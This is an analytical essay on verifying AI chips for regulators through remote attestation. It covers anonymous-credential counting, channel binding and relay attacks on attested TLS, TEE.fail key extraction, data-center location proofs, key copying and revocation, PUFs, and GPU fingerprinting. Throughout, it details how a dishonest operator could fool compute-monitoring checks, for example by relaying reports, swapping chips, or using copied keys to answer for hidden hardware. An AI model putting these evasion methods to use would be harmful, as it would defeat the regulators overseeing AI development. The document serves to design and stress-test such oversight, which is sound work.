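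For substitution of work, the result depends on whether B is registered. If it is, the regulator can require a report from B, which will show whether B runs the firmware that keeps a log. Once every registered chip keeps and submits a log, the operator can't hide a job by presenting only A's log, because the job will appear in B's. If B is not registered, its work appears in no submitted log, and A's log remains accurate. The regulator would then need other evidence of the work, such as a finished model that the declared chips could not have trained in the time available.

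### When the credential hides which chip answered

The register works because each report identifies the chip that signed it. Some attestation systems hide the chip's identity to protect the owner's privacy. The TPM standard, for example, includes Direct Anonymous Attestation, which proves that a genuine TPM signed a report without revealing which one. Parno notes that this allows the cuckoo attack. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe devices that create a new key for each session and certify it with a group signature, which shows that a member of the group signed but not which member. Even if the verifier establishes that one session key belongs to the device on the table, it has to do so again when the key changes.

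Operators might ask for anonymity in the regulation of AI chips too. A company may not want a regulator to track individual chips between sites, and a state might demand the same protection in a treaty. The regulator might agree, reasoning that it only needs to know how many compliant chips there are.

With anonymous group signatures, the regulator cannot even tell how many chips answered. Suppose an operator declares 100 chips, and the regulator sends 100 challenges at once, each with a different nonce and a one-second deadline. Every answer must have a valid group signature and the approved measurements. If signing takes 10 milliseconds and the messages take no time to travel, one chip can answer all 100 challenges in exactly one second. The signatures all differ because the nonces do, so the regulator cannot distinguish them from the signatures of 100 chips.

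More generally, if a signature takes s seconds and the deadline is D seconds, one chip can answer for D/s chips, rounded down. In this example, a hundred compliant chips could answer for a fleet of 10,000. To limit each chip to one answer, the regulator would have to set a deadline shorter than the time two signatures take, which is 20 milliseconds here, and honest operators on slow connections would miss it.

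A designer can restore the count with a tag that stays the same for one period. Each chip contains a fixed secret x, which nobody else knows. The regulator announces a label p for the period, such as the date, and the chip computes

T = F(x, p),

where F is a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know x. The chip includes T and p in the text that it signs. During the period, every report from the same chip has the same tag, while reports from different chips have different ones. The regulator sends its 100 challenges and counts the distinct tags. If one chip answered them all, it finds 100 valid signatures and a single tag.

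When the label changes, all the tags change, so the regulator can't match Monday's tags with Tuesday's to follow a chip from day to day. A tag serves as a pseudonym, and each chip has only one in each period. Desmedt and colleagues stated a similar rule for people in 1987, that someone who uses pseudonyms should have only one in each organization.

The method fails if the operator can choose the label. The operator could give one chip a hundred labels and get a hundred different tags, so the regulator must check that every report contains the label it announced. For the same reason, the chip must not compute the tag from the nonce, which is different in every challenge. The count must also fit within one period. If it runs from 23:55 to 00:05, a chip can answer once under each date and be counted twice.

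A chip must also be unable to get a second secret. Desmedt and colleagues describe people who acquire several names by registering repeatedly in an identity system, and conclude that some organization has to make sure each person has only one. For chips, the manufacturer could issue one anonymous credential for each device identity key and keep a record of the keys it has served. If the firmware builds reports correctly, the regulator can take the tag from the signed text. A more cautious design would add a zero-knowledge proof that the tag and the credential contain the same secret, so that a modified chip could not invent tags.

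With tags, the regulator can count the chips that answered but still can't require an answer from B specifically. Suppose an operator has registered 100 chips, 10 of which run the old release, and also has 10 unregistered chips with the approved firmware. The regulator sends 100 challenges and receives 100 valid answers with 100 different tags. Ten of those answers come from the unregistered chips, so the ten chips on the old release never have to answer.

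## Linking the report to its connection and host machine

A verifier with a register of chip keys can tell which chip signed a report, but not which program delivered it or which server holds the chip. The program matters if the verifier exchanges anything else over the same connection, such as a usage log. The server matters if the verifier combines a GPU's report with a CPU's and treats the two as describing one machine.

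### Channel binding

Suppose a regulator runs its own monitoring program in a confidential virtual machine on the operator's server. The program gathers usage logs from the GPUs, and the regulator downloads them over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. To supply false logs, the operator runs an ordinary program, P, that accepts the regulator's connection in the monitor's place. P forwards the regulator's nonce to the real virtual machine and receives a genuine report signed by the CPU. P then sends the regulator this report, followed by logs the operator invented.

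*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes this kind of relay. The usual defense is channel binding, which puts information about the connection into the text that the CPU signs. A CPU's report has a field that software in the virtual machine can fill with data of its choice. On Intel's processors the field holds 64 bytes, enough for a 512-bit hash. A typical design works as follows:

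1. The monitor creates a key pair, sends out the public key pk and keeps the private key sk in encrypted memory.
2. The regulator sends a nonce r.
3. The monitor computes d = H(r ‖ pk) and places it in the field. The CPU signs d together with its measurements of the virtual machine.
4. While setting up the TLS connection, the monitor signs a log of the opening messages with sk.
5. The regulator verifies the report, recomputes d from its own r and the pk it received, and uses pk to check the signature on the log.

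If P presents a public key of its own, the regulator's hash won't match the one in the report. If P presents pk, it cannot sign the log without sk. The nonce is still necessary because without it P could reuse an old report for as long as the monitor kept the same key.

This design binds the report to a key, so it binds the report to a connection only if nobody outside the virtual machine has a copy of that key.

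### Relay attacks on attested TLS

Protocols that combine TLS with attestation are called attested TLS. Many of them send the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Sardar models these protocols in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (2026) using ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical descriptions of protocols for attacks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues later describe the results and the vendors' responses in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026).

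In a TLS handshake, the client chooses a secret x and sends gˣ, and the server chooses a secret y and sends gʸ. Both can compute gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper cannot. TLS derives further keys from this shared secret and the messages exchanged so far. Sardar defines three levels of binding, according to which secret the report is tied to:

| Level | Secret | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret gˣʸ | The public values gˣ and gʸ |
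| 2 | The key that encrypts the client's handshake messages | gˣʸ and the complete first message from each side |
| 3 | The key that encrypts the client's data | gˣʸ and all messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake |

Suppose a client accepts a report in a connection with secret u, and the server issued that report in a connection with secret v. A protocol achieves a given level if u and v are always equal. In a relay, P has one connection to the regulator and another to the virtual machine, so u and v differ. Level 3 implies the other two. It also matters most in practice, because a client sends its confidential data encrypted under the level 3 key.

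Sardar and colleagues tested seven candidates for the signed field, each made from one or more of four values: the random number in the client's first TLS message, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and an "early exporter", which TLS derives from the client's first message. They report a formal proof that all seven are insecure.

The attack is easiest when the field contains only the client's random TLS number. P copies that number into its own connection to the virtual machine and forwards the resulting report. According to Sardar, a Meta AI service still used this design after the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the service extensively without using formal methods.

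Designs that include the server's public key are harder to attack, because P needs a copy of sk. P might get one through a software bug, or because someone outside the virtual machine created the key and delivered it at startup. Sardar and colleagues add that a faulty random number generator could make the key predictable. With sk, P can itself complete the handshake with the regulator, and the report it obtains from the real virtual machine contains the right public key.

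Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that trusted organizations endorse their machines, calls designs that bind the server's certificate "robust" and reserves "weak" for those that bind only a nonce. That judgment is reasonable if the private key is safe, but less reassuring when the attacker owns the server and can tamper with it.

### Binding after the handshake

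The proposed repair is to finish the handshake before asking for a report. Both sides then derive a value E, called an exporter, from the secrets of the completed connection. The monitor places the hash H(r ‖ E) in the signed field, and the regulator compares it with the same hash computed from its own r and E.

A stolen sk no longer helps P, because P's connection to the regulator has a different exporter (E₁) from its connection to the virtual machine (E₂). The report contains a hash of E₂, which doesn't match the hash of E₁ that the regulator expects. This works only if the monitor calculates the exporter from its own connection. If it accepted a value from outside, P could give it E₁.

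A report sent during the handshake cannot do this, because the key for level 3 depends on messages sent after it. Sardar concludes that such designs reach level 2 at most. In a mailing-list post, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar also argues that these designs add needless complexity, since a long connection requires new reports later anyway. Sardar knows of no attacks on attestation after the handshake, though that is weaker evidence than a security proof.

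*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TLSLatch. It attests that the server's gʸ originated inside the virtual machine and holds back outgoing traffic until this check succeeds. If y never leaves protected memory, P cannot compute the keys. TLSLatch works with existing applications and TLS libraries, which makes it attractive for services that are already running.

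Vendors have largely accepted the findings. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, a response from an affected vendor, acknowledges that none of the implementations analyzed reached even level 1. A public vulnerability database listed the flaw in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In July, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft with a vulnerable design was withdrawn by its authors, and in September the company Privasys moved two of its TLS libraries to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered products from Meta and Edgeless Systems vulnerable that month.

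With sound channel binding, the regulator knows that the logs it receives come from the monitor named in the report, but not which server the monitor is running on or whether the GPUs listed in the logs did the work.

### How a GPU joins a virtual machine

The regulator's TLS connection ends in software on the CPU and does not involve the GPU. Different chips sign the CPU and GPU reports, using keys certified by different manufacturers, and neither report includes a reference to the other by default.

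The driver inside the virtual machine connects the CPU and GPU by opening an SPDM session. SPDM's key exchange is much like the one in TLS. The driver and the GPU each send a new public value, and the GPU signs a log of the exchange with a certified key. Both sides then derive session keys and use them to encrypt commands and data. The operator's software still carries the traffic between CPU and GPU, but it cannot read the encrypted contents or change them unnoticed.

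The driver can conclude that its data goes to the GPU that authenticated the session. The session doesn't prove that this GPU is in the same server, because the operator could in principle forward the encrypted traffic to a GPU elsewhere, although this would be slow. The work would then run on the distant GPU, so the session is better evidence of which chip does the work than of where that chip is.

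The regulator is not a party to the session and does not have its keys. It learns about the session only from software in the virtual machine.

### One verdict for two devices

Several companies offer to check both reports together. When Intel's attestation service does this, client software collects the two reports separately, and Intel puts its own verdict and NVIDIA's into one signed token.

A shared token shows only that Intel received the two reports in one request and that both passed. According to Intel's documentation, the GPU's server can be "local or remote", as long as the driver runs on the same server as the GPU. Intel also explains that trust in the GPU relies on the CPU side, which manages the secure channel between them. The token's reliability therefore depends on the software that collected the reports.

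Employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a standard that defines a format for verdicts on Intel-based confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). An optional entry in the verdict records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", as true, false or unknown. A regulator that receives "true" would still need to know what the verifier had accepted as proof.

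The draft is meant for a customer who wants to release a secret only if every component passes. It assumes the hardware stays the same after setup and requires the cloud provider to block changes, such as plugging in another GPU. Any change requires a complete new check.

The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. Training a large model usually depends on heavy traffic over such links, so the draft's format does not yet cover the workloads that regulators care about most.

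### Putting the CPU's key in the GPU's nonce

A common suggestion is to link the two reports through the GPU's nonce. Software in the virtual machine computes n = H(r ‖ pk), where r is the regulator's nonce and pk is now a public key that the CPU's report also covers. The software sends n to the GPU, which signs it. The regulator sees that both reports refer to pk and concludes that the GPU is attached to that virtual machine.

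The GPU's report doesn't prove that the GPU is connected to the virtual machine, because a GPU will sign any 32 bytes and has no information about where they came from. Suppose the virtual machine is on a server with chip B, which runs the old firmware. The operator copies n, sends it to another server with chip A, and returns A's report. Both n in A's report and pk in the CPU's report are correct, but A has never exchanged any data with the virtual machine.

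The matching values show that someone who knew r and pk asked A for a report. That could have been the operator, since pk is public and the operator carries r. Keeping pk secret until the GPU has signed wouldn't help, because the operator could forward n without knowing what went into it.

The link can also run in the opposite direction, with a hash of the GPU's report in the field that the CPU signs. This shows that the software in the virtual machine had a copy of the GPU's report, but the operator could have supplied the copy from another server.

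Either method can work, but the software in the virtual machine has to open an SPDM session with the GPU, obtain the report, confirm that the same chip authenticated the session and signed the report, and send its work only through that session. The CPU's report includes measurements of this software, so the regulator can check that it is an approved version. The regulator then relies on the software to confirm that the GPU is attached, and on the CPU's signature to confirm that this software is running.

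To fake the link, an operator must therefore get false data past the approved software, change the software without changing its measurements, or forge the CPU's report. None of these requires breaking the GPU. Even a sound link covers only the GPUs that the virtual machine uses.

### TEE.fail and the copied CPU key

In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that forging the CPU's report was practical for someone with physical access to a server (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They obtained attestation keys from Intel processors whose security status was fully up to date, which let them sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection.

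They also used the forged CPU reports against NVIDIA's GPU attestation, presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, entirely outside the protected environment, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They did not need the GPU's key, because the report was a real one from a GPU that was not running the applications.

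The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier estimates for this type of attack were around $170,000. Key extraction had seemed to belong toward the expensive end of the scale O'Gara and colleagues use to rank attackers. At this price, almost any company that owns AI servers can afford it, although it still requires skill and unsupervised access to the machine.

Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. A relay against attested TLS needs such a key, so Sardar's assumption that sk might leak is realistic when the operator possesses the server. Attestation after the handshake would stop the relay, but it would not stop an operator who could also forge the CPU's report.

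Intel (2025) responded that it still considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protections. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. Because both companies exclude these attacks, official severity scores are a poor guide for a regulator. Sardar and colleagues compare the TLS flaw's score of 7.5 with the scores of other attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. TEE.fail has no score in their comparison because it has no entry in the vulnerability database, but it is probably more serious than the TLS flaw for a regulator facing a dishonest owner.

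Chuang and colleagues expect this type of attack to remain possible on current processors. They suggest accepting reports only from CPUs known to be in physically secure places, or requiring proof that a machine is in a trusted cloud.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which uses certified TPMs, to provide this kind of proof. The verifier receives a report from the server's TPM and one from the CPU.

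Requesting both a CPU report and a TPM report does not by itself prevent a mix-and-match attack. Suppose the operator of an online service runs a confidential virtual machine on a server in its own office, where it can tamper with the hardware, and also rents a server from Google. A customer sends a nonce and requests both reports. The office CPU signs its report, but the operator forwards the TPM request to the rented server, which has a certificate from Google. Both reports are genuine and contain the right nonce, and if the two servers run the same software, the measurements also agree. The customer wrongly concludes that the virtual machine is in Google's data center.

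DCEA links the reports through a chain of keys:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature measures the hypervisor and a software TPM, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The software TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those records have approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
3. The confidential virtual machine places a hash of the same public key in the CPU's report.
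4. The verifier checks both reports, the hash and the data center's certificate for the physical TPM. It also compares the startup measurements in the CPU's report with those from the software TPM.

If the operator now substitutes a TPM report from the rented server, a different key will have signed it, so the hash in the CPU's report won't match. If the operator alters the hypervisor or the software TPM, the records in the physical TPM change and the attestation key stops working.

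The operator could instead trick the virtual machine in the office into using the rented server's software TPM from the start, so that the CPU's report contains the hash of that TPM's key. Rezabek and colleagues compare measurements to show that both reports come from one machine. But they also point out that identical software produces identical measurements, so matching measurements alone cannot identify a machine. Because Intel's reports contain an identifier unique to the processor, a verifier could detect the substitution with a list from the data center that pairs each TPM with the processor in the same server. Without such a list, the verifier has to assume that approved software on the rented server will not supply TPM reports to a virtual machine elsewhere.

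### The prototype and the proof

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only large provider they found that offered both Intel's confidential virtual machines and whole servers with access to a physical TPM. AMD's processors lack the necessary measurements of software that loads after startup. Arm's design has them, but the researchers knew of no commercially available hardware that implemented it.

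They timed each operation 500 times:

| Operation | Approximate average time |
|---|---|
| Report from a software TPM | 0.3 seconds |
| Report from a physical TPM | 0.55 seconds |
| CPU report on Google Cloud | 0.05 seconds |
| CPU report on a local server | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparison of measurements | 0.2 seconds |

They give a total of about 0.6 seconds, which matches the sum for a software TPM and a CPU report on Google Cloud. With a physical TPM, the total would be about 0.8 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.85 seconds on the local server. If the regulator checked hourly, even the slowest combination would take only 0.05 percent of each hour, so speed is not an obstacle.

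The paper also contains a security proof that compares DCEA with an imaginary processor that can truthfully attest that it is in a particular cloud. The proof shows that an adversary who controls all the messages and the host's software, including the hypervisor, cannot make DCEA behave detectably differently from this ideal processor.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures of the CPU or the TPM, that nobody tampers with the hardware, that the manufacturers' keys are sound, and that the data center's owner issues certificates correctly. It therefore doesn't cover the forgery in TEE.fail. An operator that had copied the key from a processor in its office could forge a CPU report containing the hash of a rented server's TPM key. A verifier would catch this only by checking that the processor identified in the report belongs to the data center.

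*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach) describes Platform Ownership Endorsement, an Intel system that makes this check. The cloud provider signs a statement that a processor with a certain identifier is in its inventory, and the verifier looks for the same identifier in the CPU's report. This is simpler than DCEA but provides no evidence about the hypervisor. The two systems could be used together.

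### When the data center's owner is the suspect

DCEA and Platform Ownership Endorsement both rely on evidence from the data center's owner, even when the owner is under investigation. This could happen often, because many of the largest AI developers own or control data centers.

A dishonest owner could certify a TPM in an undeclared building. It could also carry out a physical attack in its own server hall, and the reports would correctly locate the machine there. The security proof would still be correct, but one of its assumptions would be false. The owner's reputation is a weaker safeguard here, because the owner may expect to gain more from a hidden training run than from its hosting business.

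The owner could also move a machine after certifying it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a server taken from its data center can keep producing acceptable evidence until the owner's statement expires or the owner updates its inventory. If these statements were valid for a year, a server moved the day after certification would pass for almost a year. A shorter validity period wouldn't help against an owner who was willing to sign a new statement for the moved server.

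These systems are more useful to a regulator when a developer rents its chips, because the developer then has no physical access to them and the cloud provider can vouch for the machines without vouching for itself. The provider still earns money from the developer, so the regulator might want penalties for false certificates.

A developer with its own data center would need someone else to vouch for its machines. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify machines on private premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. An inspector could list the CPU, TPM and GPUs in each server, seal the case and sign the list on the regulator's behalf. A report from a GPU not on the list would then fail even if it came with a valid CPU report. DCEA's prototype does not include a GPU, so the regulator would still depend on software in the virtual machine to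 confirm that a listed GPU was doing the work. It would also depend on the seals, because an owner that could open the case unnoticed between inspections could copy the CPU's key and forge that confirmation.

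## What ties a key to one piece of silicon

An inspector who lists the GPUs in a server is listing their keys. The list stays accurate only while each key remains in the hardware where the inspector found it. The operator can take the server apart and may also be able to copy a key out of a chip.

### Die, package, board and server

"One GPU" can mean a die, a package or a board. The die is the piece of silicon that computes. It sits in a package with its memory, the package is part of a board, and a server often holds eight boards. NVIDIA's Blackwell data-center GPUs have two dies in one package, which software treats as a single GPU.

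According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns the device identity key into fuses during manufacturing, so the key stays with the die. The board holds other things that a verifier might mistake for identity, including the VBIOS, a small memory chip with the confidential-computing setting, the serial number label and, on some boards, a separate security controller that checks the GPU's firmware before it starts. The table shows how an operator can separate these from the die.

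| What the operator does | Device identity key | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the board to another server | Same | Nothing in the GPU's report, if the driver and firmware match |
| Remounts the package on another board | Same | The VBIOS and stored settings come from the new board |
| Installs a different driver | Same | Some measurements, and possibly the attestation key |
| Puts a different package on the old board | Different | The label on the board stays the same |

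Moving a board to another server takes minutes and leaves no trace in the GPU's own report. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can detach, reattach and remove GPUs. Swapping one genuine GPU for another doesn't harm a cloud customer, but it does harm a regulator that has approved chip B for a particular server. Moving a chip package to another board takes special soldering equipment, and it would make a register of board labels wrong. The regulator should therefore register the device identity key and use the label only to find the board.

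Some identifiers can change without any rework. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains that a factory reset gives an Intel processor a new platform identifier. A regulator that had registered the old identifier would see a known processor disappear and an unknown one appear.

### NVIDIA's keys and certificates

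The H100's attestation key depends on a fused secret and measurements of some of the firmware. Since some GPU firmware ships with the driver, a driver update may produce a new attestation key. This is another reason to register the device identity key.

To connect a report to NVIDIA, the checking software needs five certificates:

| Certificate | Source | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The device identity key certified this attestation key |
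| Device identity | GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner key certified this device identity key |
| Provisioner | Driver | The model key certified the provisioner key |
| Model | Driver | The root key certified the model key |
| Root | Driver, but the software substitutes its own copy | Nothing further, since it is the starting point |

If every signature is valid, then someone with the private attestation key signed the report, someone with the private device identity key certified the attestation key, and NVIDIA once certified that device identity key for one GPU. To conclude that the GPU signed the report, the verifier must also assume that neither private key, nor the secret that produced the attestation key, has ever left the GPU. The certificates can't confirm this, because copying a key doesn't change them.

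A copy of the key can exist outside the chip before the chip is sold. If a factory generates the key on its own equipment and then writes it into the chip, the factory has a copy, at least briefly. The Ritual author thinks Intel and AMD "almost certainly" keep the root key material for their processors, but calls the argument speculative.

The tie between a key and its chip can also fail later, if someone extracts the key. Tee and Happel point to ion beams and laser microscopes as possible tools for extracting GPU keys. Gu and colleagues consider it difficult to open the package and probe the connections, with a high chance of ruining the silicon. The TEE.fail attack extracted CPU keys without such tools and without opening the package.

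### What a copied key allows

An operator who has a copy of B's attestation key can write a program that answers challenges as B would, by signing any nonce the regulator sends and filling in the approved measurements. The attestation certificate limits this copy to one version of the startup firmware, because NVIDIA's software rejects a report if its firmware identifier doesn't match the one in the certificate. A copy of the device identity key removes that limit, since the operator can use it to certify a new attestation key for any version.

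B can then run any workload, in any country, while an ordinary computer at the declared address answers attestation requests for it. A register normally forces an operator to have one chip for each registered identity, but an operator who has copied all the keys can use one computer to answer for the whole fleet.

The extraction must leave B in working order, because the operator wants to compute with it. An attack that destroys the chip is therefore of little use against a register of individual keys, and a non-destructive attack has to succeed on every chip the operator wants to hide. Anonymous credentials remove these limits if the regulator accepts a signature from any member of the group and doesn't count distinct members. The operator can then destroy one chip to extract its credential and use that credential to answer for thousands of chips.

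A stolen provisioner key would be worse, because the thief could use it to certify chips that never existed. A register compiled at the factory would still expose the fakes, since their keys would not be on it.

### Revoking a copied key

NVIDIA's checking software looks up each certificate in the chain through an online service, so once NVIDIA revokes B's device identity certificate, every report that depends on it fails. If the leaked key was higher up the chain, such as a provisioner key that had certified 50,000 GPUs, revoking its certificate would make all of those GPUs fail attestation, including those whose owners did nothing wrong.

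B and its copy use the same certificate, so revoking it blocks both. Nobody can then restore B by giving it a new fused key. A company that buys B secondhand, unaware that the previous owner copied the key, ends up with a chip that cannot pass another check.

Intel's resettable identifier avoids this problem. After a reset, statements about the old identifier no longer apply, and an honest owner can obtain new ones. But a dishonest owner can extract the new key too. The Ritual author says the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes and that the weakness lasts as long as the hardware.

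NVIDIA also can't revoke the certificate until someone notices the copy, and the owner of B, who made it, has no reason to report it. A "good" answer from the revocation service means only that NVIDIA has no reason to distrust the certificate.

### Catching two holders of one identity

A counter can expose a careless operator. Suppose the last report before the copying was number 500. The copy sends the regulator report 501, and on the same day a customer renting B gets a different report 501 from the real chip. If the two verifiers compare reports, they know something is wrong, because a properly working chip never uses a number twice. To find such conflicts routinely, all verifiers would have to send B's reports to a shared log.

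The operator can avoid the conflict with a small program that assigns the numbers. After the copy has used 501 to 520, the operator asks B for twenty reports and discards them. At 100 signatures a second, B catches up in a fifth of a second.

Keeping B's reports consistent with the copy's is harder if each report also contains a hash of the previous one and B stores that hash in protected memory. B's report 521 would then contain the hash of its own discarded report 520, not of the report 520 that the copy sent to the regulator. To avoid a conflict, the operator has to let one holder of the key do all the signing. It could let the copy answer every request, so that B never signs anything and there are no reports from B to compare with the copy's.

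Checking for simultaneous answers has the same weakness. If a chip can sign at most 100 reports a second and the log contains 150 from B in one second, there must be a second signer. To avoid detection, the operator only has to keep the total below 100.

These methods work better against a thief who copies a key without the owner's help, because the thief and the owner can't coordinate. They catch an owner who copies the key only if the owner makes a mistake. An owner with the key and a record of past messages can produce any sequence of reports that the real chip could have produced, so signed messages alone will never expose a careful owner.

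An inspector can make existing copies useless by visiting in person. The inspector puts B's board in a shielded test machine, has the chip generate a new key in rewritable protected memory, and records the public half. Copies made before the visit lack that key. This would fail over a network, because the copy could generate its own key and present it as B's.

### Identity from manufacturing variation

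A chip can also derive its identity from flaws that the factory can't reproduce. Transistors made to the same design differ slightly, and a circuit that turns these differences into a number is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. The review *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) covers one type that uses ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Two loops of the same design run at slightly different speeds, and comparing them gives one bit. Memory cells can also serve as PUFs, because many tend to settle on the same value each time the power comes on.

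A weak PUF accepts only a few inputs and usually supplies a key, while a strong PUF accepts so many that a verifier can send it a new challenge each time.

A key has to be exactly right, but the readings vary with temperature, voltage and age. A simple form of error correction works as follows:

1. At enrolment, the chip picks a random bit s and reads 15 memory cells.
2. It compares s with each reading and stores 15 helper bits, with 0 for "same" and 1 for "different".
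3. At each later start, it reads the cells again and flips every reading whose helper bit is 1. Each result is a vote for the value of s.
4. It takes the majority.

If each reading is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about one time in 30,000. A 128-bit key made this way needs 1,920 cells and comes out wrong about once in 230 starts. With seven cells per bit, it would come out wrong in 30 percent of starts. Commercial designs use more efficient codes, but they also need extra cells to reduce errors. The helper bits can be public. They reveal which cells agree with each other, but if the cells are independent and unbiased, they do not reveal s.

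Someone who opens the chip while it is off finds no stored key. While the chip is running, however, the key is an ordinary number. The silicon can't be cloned, but an attacker who reads out the key has a copy as good as one taken from a fuse. The Ritual author describes research on a signing chip in which probing would tend to destroy the silicon's variations, but the research is a four-year program with no product yet.

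With a strong PUF, the verifier can accept an inexact response. The factory records a chip's responses to a set of challenges, and the verifier later checks whether a new response is close enough to the recorded one. This works if repeated readings of one chip differ much less than readings of different chips. Suppose each response has 256 bits, and two readings differ in about 13 bits (5 percent) when they come from the same chip and about 128 (half) when they come from different chips. If the verifier accepts up to 64 differences, the chance that a given wrong chip passes is below one in 10¹⁵.

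The main threat is a modelling attack, in which someone collects enough responses to predict the rest. In a well-known type of strong PUF, two signals race through a series of stages, and the challenge determines their paths. A version with 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, but because the delays add up, about 65 numbers describe the circuit. Ordinary machine learning can estimate them from a few thousand responses. An outside attacker might struggle to collect that many, but an operator can query its own chip for as long as it likes.

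The enrolment records need protection too. MIT News (2026) reports that fingerprint schemes typically keep secret information on a third party's server, which makes the server a target. It also describes an MIT manufacturing method that avoids the need to store it there, but the method would not help existing AI chips.

### Fingerprints of NVIDIA's H200

Existing GPUs also vary from chip to chip, and software can measure some of this variation without a dedicated circuit. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on reporting by *IEEE Spectrum*, mentions an experiment that produced unique identifiers for H200 GPUs. The article suggests that authorities could use these identifiers to confirm that the chip answering is the one they approved for export. The description fits a study by Tee and Happel, who propose replacing keys with fingerprints because an operator might extract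 the keys.

The fingerprinting program runs on all of the GPU's many processors. On each one, one thread at a time tries to add one to a shared counter, and the value it reads shows its place in the queue. The order depends partly on small physical differences between GPUs. A seed from the verifier determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. Without seeds, an operator could save one fingerprint and keep replaying it.

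Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They treated eight of the ten runs as the factory record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They measured the distance between two fingerprints as the sum of the differences between their entries, and chose the GPU with the closest fingerprint in the record.

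| Method | GPUs identified correctly | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

These are good results for a first attempt with no machine learning. But a regulator checking 10,000 GPUs once a day would get 120 wrong matches a day at the single-run error rate, and the confidence interval for two runs still allows for as many as 150. The error rate would probably rise with more GPUs in the record, because each fingerprint would have more near neighbors. The test was also easier than the regulator's task because every GPU tested was in the record, whereas a regulator also has to recognize a chip that isn't. That requires a cutoff distance, which may be hard to set because some repeated runs on the same GPU differed considerably.

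A regulator needs to recognize a chip for years, but nobody knows how long these fingerprints last. Tee and Happel list the effects of transport, power cycles, temperature and aging as open questions. Results from an older technique suggest that the fingerprints might not last long enough. In *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026), scripts in a web browser fingerprint the user's GPU. In a test of 2,550 devices, adding this technique to an existing tracking method extended the average tracking time from 17.5 to 28 days, according to Bitdefender's *Researchers discover how to use GPU based fingerprinting for user tracking*.

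Another fingerprint comes from the GPU's cache, a fast memory that its processors share. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed reads from each of the 142 processors on an L40, a data-center GPU. The reads took between 222 and 339 clock cycles, depending on the position of the processor and the data. Two L40s had nearly the same average, but the patterns differed enough for a classifier to tell the cards apart every time. The patterns did not change after an hour at full load. Two cards are a very small sample, but the study is more informative about differences between chips of the same model than Alpay and Alpay's comparison of two different Blackwell products.

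The cache pattern would be easy to fake. It has no seed, so an operator can measure it once and have any computer return the stored values. The full table of 36,352 latencies is also largely redundant. Alpay and Başaran reproduce 87 percent of its variation with a formula that needs about 400 numbers, and 98 percent with about 800. The test might still help a customer who runs it on a rented machine notice that the provider has swapped the card.

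The term "GPU fingerprinting" can also refer to inferring what kind of chip was used to train an AI model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...* describes researchers who inferred the chip family from patterns in the models' published weights. This method doesn't identify individual chips.

### Can a remote verifier rely on a fingerprint?

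The factory would have to record a response for every seed the regulator plans to use, since nobody can calculate B's response without B. Daily checks for five years require 1,826 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, enrolling each GPU would take almost 12 hours. Enrolment for hourly checks would take more than 11 days per GPU.

The list of seeds must also stay secret. An operator with the list could run all 1,826 seeds on B in an hour and a half, store the results, and then send B anywhere. Without the list, the operator would have to guess 32-bit seeds, and a year of runs on B would cover only a quarter of one percent of the possible seeds.

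The operator can also move B to another building and relay the seed to it, so Tee and Happel want the verifier to time the answer as well. They warn that irregular running times could hide the delay added by the relay, and that an operator could gain time by overclocking the chip or optimizing the program.

Nothing connects the fingerprint to a report, either. An operator with a copy of B's key could sign a false report on a laptop and get the matching fingerprint from B, which is running forbidden firmware elsewhere. Protocols that use a nonce usually fix this by hashing the report or session key into the nonce. That doesn't work here, because the resulting seed would not be on the factory's list. The GPU's firmware could run the test itself and include the result in the signed report, but then the regulator would again be relying on the key.

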